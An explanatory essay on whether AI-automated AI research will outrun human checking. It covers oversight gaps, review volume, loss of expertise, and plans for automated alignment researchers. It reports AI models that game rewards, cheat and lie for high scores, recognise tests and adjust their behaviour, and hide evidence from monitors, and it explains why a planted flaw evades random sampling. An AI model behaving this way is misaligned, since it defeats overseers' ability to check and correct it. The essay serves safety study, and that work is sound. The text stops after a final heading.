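# Will AI Research Outrun Human Checking?

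## What it means for AI research to outrun human checking

AI research would outrun human checking if AI systems came to do research better than the best human researchers before people, with whatever tools they have, could tell the good results from the bad or deceptive ones. Whether this will happen is a question in AI safety and AI governance. AI companies already use their best models to help build better ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, found that each new generation of models takes on tasks that previously needed people.

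Suppose an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks with tools such as a code editor, develops a new method for training language models. It hands over several thousand lines of code, the results of three hundred experiments and a forty-page write-up, according to which the method cuts the cost of training by a third. A research lead at the company has to decide whether to use it for the next model. She can read the write-up in an afternoon, but checking the code properly would take her a week or more, and rerunning the experiments would use computing power that other teams want. She could wrongly reject a real advance, or she could accept a flawed method and put an error, or something worse, into a model that will then help design its successor.

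Producing such a method takes research ability, which means being able to choose a question, design and run the work, judge the result and decide what to do next. Toner and colleagues divide the work at AI companies between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas should get computing time, and research engineers, who write the code, keep the experiments running and fix what breaks. At the time of the workshop, AI systems seemed to help most with the engineering, especially coding. Superhuman research ability means doing the whole job better than the best human researchers, so a system that only writes flawless code for experiments a person chose does not have it.

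Checking means establishing, with as much confidence as a decision requires, that a piece of research is correct and free of hidden harms. The agent's method might cut costs as promised but still leave the new model with a habit nobody asked for, such as a tendency to approve its own faulty code. The confidence required depends on the consequences of being wrong. A company can try a doubtful method on a small model and then discard the model, but it would be much more reluctant to discard a flagship model.

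### Faster than humans, better than humans

Most accounts of AI speeding up AI research describe the same kind of work getting done faster. One machine learning researcher at the 2025 workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the extreme case, in which AI makes researchers ten times as productive, to each of them living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Researchers in such bubbles would get more done, but they wouldn't need ideas that a good researcher outside couldn't have had, given the same amount of time.

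An AI system would be better at research than the best people if it picked more fruitful questions or learned more from an ambiguous result. The evidence of this so far is fragmentary. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), in some cases beating human experts. This is a narrow kind of research judgement, since choosing between two ideas is much easier than coming up with one.

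AI research can outrun human checking through speed alone. A thousand copies of a system no more skilled than an average engineer, running overnight, would produce more work than a review team could check. A slow but brilliant system would give reviewers plenty of time, but they might not understand its work.

### Three ways that checking can fail

The research lead's check might fail because there is too much output to read, because the work is too hard to understand, or because something has shaped the work to mislead her.

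Volume is the easiest of these to measure. Kwa (2026), also at METR, starts from the AI company Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job, but reviewers still have all of that code to check. At a closed-door workshop, an employee of a leading AI company, possibly Anthropic, described using internal tools to generate around a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. For the research lead, volume means forty new training methods a week instead of one. The remedies are more reviewers, automated tests for routine faults, random checks of the rest, or a cap on output.

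None of that helps when the research is too difficult for reviewers to understand. If the argument for a method rests on mathematics that nobody at the company knows, a hundred reviewers will be no more able to check it than one. Chan and colleagues list the use of novel mathematics as one way AI research might become harder for people to follow, and Toner and colleagues report that researchers already struggle to understand fully what current systems produce. Reviewers need help understanding the argument or a way to check the result without understanding it. They can break the argument into steps small enough to judge one at a time, ask a second AI system to point out the weak steps, or find a simple test that settles the question regardless of the theory. Scalable oversight is the general name for methods that let weaker judges, human or AI, supervise systems more capable than themselves.

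Deception includes reward hacking as well as deliberate lying. Reward hacking is earning a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. For example, an agent whose training rewarded benchmark gains may deliver a method that games the benchmark. Scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from its overseers in order to pursue them later, is more serious. There are milder pressures too. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* that training by reward discourages a model from pointing out problems in its own work, because it loses reward when it does. To guard against all of these, the reviewer has to treat the AI author as a possible opponent, by replicating its results on machines it cannot touch, using tests it has not seen and keeping records it cannot alter.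 METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat their tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, as the systems start to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can be useless against another. Say that 50 of 1,000 results contain honest errors and that reviewers examine 60 results at random. The chance that they meet at least one error is about 96 per cent, and they also get a rough idea of how common errors are. Now say that a single result contains a flaw that its author planted. The same sample includes that result 6 per cent of the time. (Both figures assume that a reviewer who looks straight at a flaw recognises it, which is exactly what difficulty takes away.)

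Explanations have a similar weakness. When a method is hard to understand, a clear account from the agent itself is about the best help a checker could get, but it is also the best way to deceive the checker if training has favoured looking right over being right. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that models are "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right".

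### Automated AI research and the oversight gap

In automated AI research, AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. It ranges from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that run every stage. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Some writers use the term only for a loop with no people in it, as in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The broader sense is more useful for asking how much of the loop people can still check.

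An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress, with years of advances compressed into months or less. METR noted in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that some economic models predict one if AI agents take over AI research. Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an explosion, because experiments need computing power, which may not grow as fast as the supply of ideas, and some stage of the research may be hard to automate. The workshop participants broadly agreed that an explosion was possible but disagreed widely about how likely it was.

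Arguments about how close AI research is to outrunning human checking often cite a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The horizon depends heavily on that rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's newest model in December 2025, METR measured a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A company that gave the model five-hour tasks would get about half of them back wrong, and someone would have to find out which ones. Those figures are now out of date, and the model's successors are hard to place on any scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the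 capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes one (the ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version (the AECI). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the AECI to estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Time horizons and indices measure what AI systems can do, so even years of increases in both wouldn't show a company whether its reviewers were keeping up.

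The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight that AI research needs (*D*) and the oversight it gets (*A*), or *D* − *A*. Chan and colleagues define a company's oversight of its AI research as the extent to which it understands the process and exercises informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI output for errors. The company's capacity for oversight (*C*) is the expertise, staff and tools it could use. *A* may be well below *C*, because a company with excellent review tools can still skip the review to save a week.

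Automation can narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time for review. AI agents leave logs and written reasoning of a kind that human colleagues do not, and a company can monitor them continuously, which few people would accept. AI tools may do some reviewing better or more cheaply than people, and more capable systems may make fewer errors, which would lower *D*. Chan and colleagues compare this with high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in assembly and still have it behave roughly as they intend.

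Automation can also widen the gap. AI researchers may produce more experiments, code and decisions per day than anyone can review. Companies may cut the staff who would have reviewed this work, and those who remain may lose the close familiarity with a codebase that lets a person notice when something is wrong. Faster progress also makes each decision matter more, since the next model may be a bigger jump than the last. The hours that automation frees could go into oversight, but they might also go into making models more capable, which adds to the oversight needed. Chan and colleagues do not claim to know the net effect, and propose metrics that might reveal it.

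### From Good to superalignment

The worry is about as old as the electronic computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and to the early computer scientist I. J. Good, who described the mechanism in 1959. In his best-known statement of it, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good thought existing machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation but that people had more imagination, so his argument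 requires a machine that has become better, not just faster.

"Unquestionably" is too strong. The argument shows that such a machine could design an improvement, but not that the next improvement will come as easily. If each step gets harder by more than the designer has improved, the process slows down. Good also said that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People would then have to judge whether what it told them was true, even though the machine is by definition far cleverer than they are.

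Nearly sixty years later, OpenAI said it faced the same difficulty. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of getting AI systems to behave as intended), wrote that humans "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". The main alignment technique at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. It works only as far as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one.

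Their plan was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does research on making AI systems behave as intended, and run it on vast amounts of computing power. They gave the problem four years and a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. The plan was attractive because it replaced a huge checking problem with a smaller one. People would have to validate a researcher about as able as themselves, and it would then help with everything beyond that. To validate it, they planned in part to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether the company's methods caught them. The team later collapsed, but Leike, now at Anthropic, still thinks that aligning a superhuman system directly is much harder than building a model that does alignment research as well as people do and that people trust to do it more than they trust themselves.

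### Why the order matters more than the date

On a chart of research level over time, an ability curve shows the level of research that AI systems can do, and a checking curve shows the level of research that people, with their tools, can check to the confidence they need before building on it. Both curves rise, and a horizontal line marks the level of the best human research. AI research outruns human checking if the ability curve crosses that line before the checking curve does.

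If the checking curve crosses first, the company can tell good superhuman research from bad. The research lead receives a method that no person would have found, learns whether it works and whether anything is hidden in it, and can set the agents to work on better checking as well. If the ability curve crosses first, she has results that may be better than anything her colleagues could produce, but no reliable way to tell. She can wait, though her competitors may not, or she can take the work on trust. If she trusts it, any flaws in the work carry over to the next model, which then does more of the research and perhaps more of the checking too.

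In human science, a bad result can influence a field for years. Transformer describes a high-profile 2006 paper that helped cement one theory of Alzheimer's disease. The paper contained clear evidence of fraud, yet the theory guided the field for nearly twenty years, possibly in the wrong direction. Biology moves slowly, but in AI research, where each generation of models shapes the next, a comparable drift could take months.

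Whether AI research outruns human checking depends more on which advances first than on the dates. Superhuman research in 2028 might be manageable if checking had reached that level in 2027, but superhuman research in 2045 might not be if checking took until 2050. This comparison is simplified, because progress in the two may be linked and checking ability can vary by task. Better AI systems may make better reviewers, and a company might be good at checking whether code runs faster but have little idea how to check what a model is aiming at.

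At the 2025 workshop, participants with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress towards very advanced systems and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much earlier. This disagreement concerns only the ability curve. When the checking curve is included, there are three views. The first is that checking will fall behind, because AI speeds up producing research more than reviewing it. The second is that checking can keep up, because judging research is often easier than doing it and AI systems can take on much of the judging. The third is that superhuman AI research is further off than the other two views assume, so people have longer to learn how to check it.

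## The case that checking will fall behind

The view that checking will fall behind comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI research speeds up as AI systems do more of it.
2. Its output grows faster than the human attention available to review it.
3. Its methods become too hard for human reviewers to follow.
4. Training rewards results that look good, so the flaws that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss, and some of them are deceptive.
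5. Unsound or deceptive work therefore passes, and companies build the next model on it.

This form of the argument could hold with steady progress and agents that have learned nothing worse than how to please a grader. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion or AI systems that plot against their makers. It does assume, though the list leaves this out, that AI reviewers fail to catch what human reviewers miss. People who hold this view generally expect AI systems to do more and more of the reviewing, but they doubt that anyone will be able to tell how well those systems do it.

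### If machine learning goes the way of mathematics

Paul Christiano made a version of this case in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself. He said that AI systems advanced mathematics more in October than it had advanced in the whole previous decade. BetaKit (2026), a Canadian technology news site, reported that he called this "an extremely alarming warning shot" and asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning, the field that produces today's AI systems.

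He thinks it could, because machine learning is a lot like mathematics. He concedes that machine learning is messier and more limited by shortages of computing power, since someone with an idea about training has to try it on hardware. But it also gets far more money and attention, because AI companies badly want to automate it.

At a press briefing the month before, according to BetaKit, he predicted that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, let alone understand, and that people would have to rely on AI systems to measure and review other AI systems. Those reviewers would be checking systems that can disguise what they are doing. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said in his third lecture that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think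 the evaluator wants.

Christiano qualified the forecast of rapid progress. He accepts that the current pace can't last forever, though he sees no evidence that it will slow in the next four years. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from a half to about two thirds in two months, though he has little confidence in the data, and that he complained that the companies hold the information that would settle the matter. He doesn't regard the shortage of computing power as a decisive objection. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the pace of AI progress has roughly doubled "even including the effects of diminishing returns and compute bottlenecks".

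The comparison with mathematics supports fast progress better than it supports unchecked progress. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that one AI-written proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean before Anthropic used its model Claude to cut it to 76,000. Nobody could have read the original, but a computer could still check it. If machine learning is enough like mathematics to have the same surge, its results may be easy to verify too. If it is too messy to verify easily, the surge looks less likely. Christiano's worry will come true only if AI research is both easy to score and hard to check.

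### How fast, and how much to read

A group that included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio worked out how quickly AI research might speed up. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write *A* for the quality of AI software and *E* for the amount of research labour, and suppose that

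d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

Here λ measures how much adding labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, better software adds labour, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement brings the next one sooner.

Averaging earlier estimates for three subfields of AI gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. A month-long safety review would finish well within the first doubling, but if it began at the start of the ninth, software quality would double twice before the reviewers reported.

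The model leaves out limits on computing power and data, and it assumes full automation, which no company has reached. In two of the three subfields, some plausible values would make progress fade instead of accelerating. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and wrote in September that the gains from automation were still below the threshold for an explosion. METR's newer finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled doesn't settle whether the acceleration will lead to further acceleration.

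Even without an explosion, there may be far too much to read. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) imagines a company with 10,000 automated researchers, each producing about 1,000 tokens a second. (A token is a fragment of text, which he counts as one word.) Working day and night, they would write about a trillion tokens a day. He compares this with the output of 1,000 people who only read, for 40 hours a week at 250 words a minute. They would read roughly 100 million words a day, so the automated researchers would write about 10,000 times as much as people could read.

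Lermen then assumes that the number of agents grows in step with the world's AI computing power, which Epoch AI found had doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate, output grows more than a hundredfold in four years, so the ratio reaches about a million by September 2030. He calls this conservative because it ignores improvements in algorithms.

Lermen's starting point is not conservative, though. The figure of 1,000 tokens a second comes from an NVIDIA report on how fast its Blackwell chips could run a model called Llama 4 Maverick. A research agent would not sustain that speed, because it spends much of its time waiting for code to run. Lermen replies that other agents would use the hardware in the meantime, but then the company would have more than 10,000 agents.

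On actual research tasks described in the supplement to Chan and colleagues' September paper, models averaged about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or about 17 tokens a second. At this rate, 10,000 agents would write some 15 billion tokens a day, about 175 times what the thousand readers could read. The 500,000-token average comes from older models, and Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten either way.

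A reading team that is behind by a factor of 175 still could not keep up. If computing power kept doubling every seven months, the ratio would return to 10,000 in about three and a half years. Lermen's trillion tokens may be reached soon. That would take about 600,000 agents at the slower rate, and he notes that people are already publicly discussing hundreds of thousands. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate ten trillion tokens a day, although it needs much of that power for its customers.

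A better objection is that nobody has to read it all. Most of those tokens would be reasoning, dead ends and failed attempts, and a professor doesn't read every note a doctoral student makes. Lermen answers that somebody has to summarize the notes. With this much material, it would have to be an AI system, which would compress the work 10,000-fold at first and a million-fold later. The human reviewer would know only what the summaries included.

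AI companies already filter the work of their agents in much this way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the companies' disclosures. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at once. Its AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of them, after AI systems have filtered and summarised the rest. People therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and at most about one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's disclosures imply that it escalates between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its agents' coding records for review.

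These figures cover monitoring for bad behaviour. They don't include researchers reading the code that agents write for them, and companies publish little about how much of this reading happens. The figures are good evidence that people can't watch the agents at work, but weaker evidence that people fail to check the results.

### What people lose when they leave the research

More readers would help only if they could recognise faults. Chan and colleagues argue in the September paper that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunities and expertise to find and fix problems.

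When the research lead ran her own experiments, she might notice something odd without looking for it, such as a suspiciously good score or a training run that recovered from a crash too quickly. If agents run the experiments, she sees a write-up, which may leave such things out. The company can give her the chance to notice them again by returning her to hands-on work for a few weeks.

Expertise is harder to replace. Engineers learn to spot subtle faults by spending years on obvious ones, and agents now fix many of those. A company might not notice the loss of training for some time, because its senior staff would still have the skills they learned before the agents arrived. By the time they left, it would have few people to replace them, and training more would take years.

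Chan and colleagues don't measure either loss, but the companies' own statements offer some support. Pistillo and colleagues quote one warning that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", and another, from OpenAI, that people could end up "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". They add that staff can judge an agent that is given a goal by whether it reaches it, but once agents also set the research priorities, staff may lose track of which goals the agents are pursuing and why.

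The research could also make the agents' reasoning harder to read. Chain of thought is the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts, and reviewers can use it to see how an agent reached a result. Lermen points out that researchers have already trained models to do some of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. An automated researcher told to make models more efficient might well adopt such a method. The model would be cheaper to run, but the company would lose part of the record it relied on for checking.

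Staff could turn to AI systems for help, as Christiano expects. Dawn Song, who co-wrote the September paper, thinks they already have to, because people can't monitor the agents unaided. Infocom, a Greek news site, noted that outside investigators needed AI to analyse the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But Chan and colleagues say that reliable oversight by AI systems is an unsolved problem and that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

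### Why the remaining flaws are the ones reviewers miss

Honest mistakes alone would be a problem, but training may also select for mistakes that get past a reviewer. In the summary they published with the lectures, Christiano and Wiblin say that current training methods produce models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

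Suppose an agent produces 100 flawed results and its graders catch 90. Training discourages the kinds of flaw behind those 90, but it reinforces whatever produced the other ten, because they were graded as correct. The next batch may contain fewer flaws, but the graders will miss a larger share of them, even if the agent isn't planning to evade them. The company sees the number of failures fall and concludes that the agent has improved, which is only partly true.

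Reading the agent's reasoning might not reveal the problem. Lermen cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In about 1 per cent of transcripts, the model wrote that it might be in a test, but probes of its internal activity found signs that it had recognised the test in about 29 per cent.

Lermen also argues that automation will help capability research much more than alignment research. An agent trying to improve a model's coding can run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. There is no comparable score for whether a model is honest or would seek power if it had the chance. Alignment researchers also have to answer questions that no experiment will settle, such as what a system should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

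This partly resolves the difficulty with Christiano's comparison. AI research can be easy to score but hard to check if the score covers only part of what matters. A company can measure whether a new training method cuts costs by a third, and that may be enough for agents to improve such methods very quickly. But the measurement won't show whether the method has also made the model behave badly in some way.

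The asymmetry also affects the reviewers. A company that wants to hand checking to AI systems needs ones it can trust, and producing those takes alignment research. If that research is the slower of the two, trustworthy reviewers will arrive after the work they are supposed to review. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Christiano hopes AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion, but someone would have to check that solution too.

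Lermen overstates the contrast in one respect. He says that models can't fake high performance on capability tasks, which is hard to reconcile with Christiano's account of models that cheat for high scores. Chan and colleagues also note that models that do well on benchmarks don't always make people more productive. Capability research is therefore harder to check than Lermen suggests, which narrows the gap between the two fields but hardly improves the overall outlook.

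Some alignment problems have a score. Anthropic set agents to work on one of these, weak-to-strong supervision, which means using a weaker model to train a stronger one. The agents could measure their progress, and Chan and colleagues cite the experiment as a case where AI systems found better solutions than human experts. The relevant distinction is therefore between work with a good score and work without one, and alignment has more of the second kind. Lermen gives reasons to expect capability research to pull ahead, but no measurement of how much faster one field is moving than the other.

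### The weakest premise

Only a modest form of the speed premise has to be true. METR's estimate of a doubling covers one company and, according to Pistillo and colleagues, concerns well-specified tasks, which automation may speed up most. But even if the pace rose no further, companies would still be adding computing power and running more agents on it. The volume premise still holds after a correction of more than fiftyfold to Lermen's estimate. Developers have already seen behaviour in their models that directly supports the claim that training rewards work that looks good, though how often this behaviour spoils research results is much less clear.

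The weakest premise is that methods will become too difficult for people to follow. Christiano's version is a prediction, and the companies' statements are warnings about what may happen. A team that accepts code it doesn't fully understand may be short of time rather than unable to follow it. A reviewer also doesn't always have to understand a method to check it. The research lead could train two small models, one with the agent's method and one without, and compare the training costs. She would learn a good deal about whether the method works, even if she never understood why, but very little about whether something harmful is hidden in it. The premise is therefore much stronger for safety than for performance, so I expect checking to fall behind on safety first.

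A large volume of AI research would not by itself make checking fall behind if the work were easy to check. When a computer can check the results, as with proofs in Lean, a company that produces a hundred times as many results can run a hundred times as many checks. When a person has to check them, the number of reviewers needed depends on how long each check takes. If 30,000 agents each deliver one result a day and a person can check a result in ten minutes, about 625 full-time reviewers could check everything. That would be expensive, and the number of reviewers would grow with the number of agents, but the company could check a random sample or cap the output instead.

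Now suppose that one result in a hundred takes an expert a full working week to check. Those 300 results a day would keep 1,500 experts busy, more than twice as many people as all the other results would need. The experts would also need the skills that a company stops teaching when agents do the hands-on work.

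## The case that checking can keep up

People who think checking can keep up want to give human reviewers less to check. They don't expect companies to hire reviewers as fast as they add agents. Jan Leike still thinks, as he did at OpenAI, that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build an automated alignment researcher whose work they can evaluate and that they can come to trust. Many copies of it could then work out how to align something more capable.

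### A researcher about as good as people

Leike first proposed this in March 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, as a "minimal viable product for alignment", borrowing the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. That December, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he argued that the system could know little biology or physics and work without memory between tasks, internet access or long-term goals. It wouldn't have to be fully aligned either. It could keep quiet about some flaws it noticed, provided people had another way to find them. People would throw away any work they couldn't rigorously evaluate.

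Part of this description is already out of date. Leike thought the system wouldn't need to run arbitrary code, but in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a Claude model to build automated researchers that devise training methods and then train other models with them.

The proposal depends on research being easier to evaluate than to produce. In 2023 Leike said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that this was true of many tasks, including alignment research. In a 2022 post he estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. The post also reports that separate committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the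 papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, which makes that result less impressive. The reviewers were also judging whether a paper deserved a place at the conference, which is easier than establishing that it is correct and hides nothing harmful.

Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers couldn't make progress together either. A person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, so every developer would have to solve it again. This is a good answer to critics who would leave the research to people, but it doesn't show that anyone can evaluate alignment research well enough.

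By January 2026 Leike was more optimistic than he had ever been. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls that early in 2025 he was so worried by models that lied and cheated on tests that he wrote an internal memo at Anthropic. Later that year the company's newer models did much better in automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. Fairly simple additions to the training data brought some kinds of misbehaviour close to zero. He calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available. They also don't measure how well people can check the models' research. Models could misbehave less often and still become harder to oversee, as Chan and colleagues say recent ones have.

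Leike says that alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, improving a model will be like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. He calls this an unsolved problem. Automated alignment research is a hard task with no clear standard for a good answer. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks of this kind and made little progress.

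He would get round this by starting the automated researcher on the parts of alignment that people can measure, and keeping it at a level they can follow in the field they know best. It may lack research taste, the sense of which questions deserve the effort, but it can try many questions and people can pick from the results. Keeping it at that level may be difficult, though, because AI systems have uneven skills. By the time the model's judgement matches a good researcher's, its mathematics may be too advanced for anyone on the team to follow.

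### Judging the work and judging the worker

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked the idea out more fully in 2025. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, uses "alignment MVP" for AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP, and it would speed up the rest of the work. If they couldn't, the MVP might be the only way to get there. People could go on supervising it for as long as their supervision was useful. (Like Leike, Carlsmith has an interest in the plan's success. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was joining the company to help design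 Claude's character.)

The research lead can look for evidence that a piece of research is sound in two ways. In output-focused evaluation, she examines the work itself by reading the agent's code or rerunning its experiments. In process-focused evaluation, she examines the agent that produced the work: how the company trained it, how it behaves on other tasks and what its internal activity suggests about its aims.

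Most real judgements mix the two. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detail counts as evidence only because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it, but a superintelligence could. Similarly, a code review that catches accidental bugs may miss deliberately hidden ones, but it is good enough if the manager has other reasons to think the programmer isn't hiding any. Researchers usually give human colleagues this benefit of the doubt. It is harder to justify for an AI system, so its output needs closer inspection.

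Process evidence matters most when nobody can judge the output directly. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three. They can train a model on level one and see whether it still does honest, competent work at level two, which gives them some idea what to expect at level three. They can also look for signs of deception inside the model. A model that deliberately manipulated its behaviour during these tests would make the first method worthless, and perhaps the second.

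How much of this evidence people need depends on the kind of research. Some alignment research has a number to improve, such as how often a model lies. More of it resembles ordinary science, in which researchers run experiments, interpret the results and test the predictions that follow. Carlsmith calls this empirical alignment research, and he thinks people can evaluate it about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. Conceptual research is work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, because no experiment or proof is available when they have to decide. His examples outside AI are philosophy and futurism, where experts still disagree about much. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it was not conceptual research by this definition because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

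Alignment needs some conceptual research too, such as working out how a future system might go wrong before anyone has built it. Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first and using it to improve the methods for evaluating conceptual research. For example, a company could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory would then try to reproduce the results with the model's help, using different methods of oversight. Since the company would already have the answers, it could see which methods work. It could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people catch them. Automated researchers could design and run thousands of such trials.

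A method that works for string theory might still fail for arguments about the behaviour of a system that doesn't exist yet. Carlsmith admits that these experiments are harder to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, where experts agree less about what good work looks like.

### Handing over in stages

Neither writer gives a timetable, but their proposals imply an order, from the work that is easiest to check to the hardest. Leike expects the transition to be gradual enough for safeguards to develop along with the models.

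Engineering is the first part of research to be automated. By January 2026, according to Leike, Claude was writing almost all of the research code, running standard experiments mostly by itself and doing most of the transcript reading. Transformer places uses like these on the lowest of four levels of automation proposed by the researchers Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton. Before delegating more, a company could have people redo a random sample of the tasks and compare the results. A failure at this stage might come from an agent's script that left out the training runs that crashed and averaged the rest. Anyone who went back to the raw logs could find the mistake, and the team might lose a week.

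The next work to delegate is research whose results can be scored. Chen and colleagues consider it comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a fix works. To justify going further, the improvement should also appear on tests the agents have never seen and on other models, without making the models less capable. The method would fail, for example, if a model stopped lying on the benchmark but still lied in long conversations. The company would then have to discard the method, add long conversations to its tests and find out what else the old tests had missed.

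Agents could then take on empirical research that has no single score, choosing their own hypotheses and experiments. Reviewers would look for predictions that later experiments confirm and results that a separate team can reproduce. They could also test the agents on questions whose answers human researchers have found but not published. The warning sign would be that each finding holds up but the agents' explanation keeps failing to predict the next one. That could take months to notice, because every individual check would pass.

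Some of this work would go into evaluation itself. Anthropic has started on this before finishing the earlier stages. Leike (2026) wrote in April that the company had set its automated researcher to work on scalable oversight because most alignment research takes taste to evaluate, and progress on oversight would let the system work on vaguer problems. He counts scalable oversight among the areas with a measure of progress, whereas Chen and colleagues list it among those that are hard to supervise. Both can be right, because a company can measure how well an oversight method works on questions with known answers, but the method is meant for questions without them. The company needs evidence that people using the method reach correct answers they couldn't have reached alone, even when the AI assistant argues for a wrong one. This step has failed if the method only makes people more confident.

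The last stage of the handover covers conceptual research and the decisions that depend on it, such as whether to accept a safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular system is safe to use. This is the most dangerous stage and the one with the weakest evidence. The company would have to rely on the agents' record in the earlier stages, on process evidence and on whatever its improved evaluation methods could find. If nobody noticed a gap in the safety case, the first sign of failure might be the harm it was supposed to rule out. Carlsmith points out that a company can usually repeat a failed training run but may not get a second try after a failure like this.

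### Reruns, cheaper checks and time

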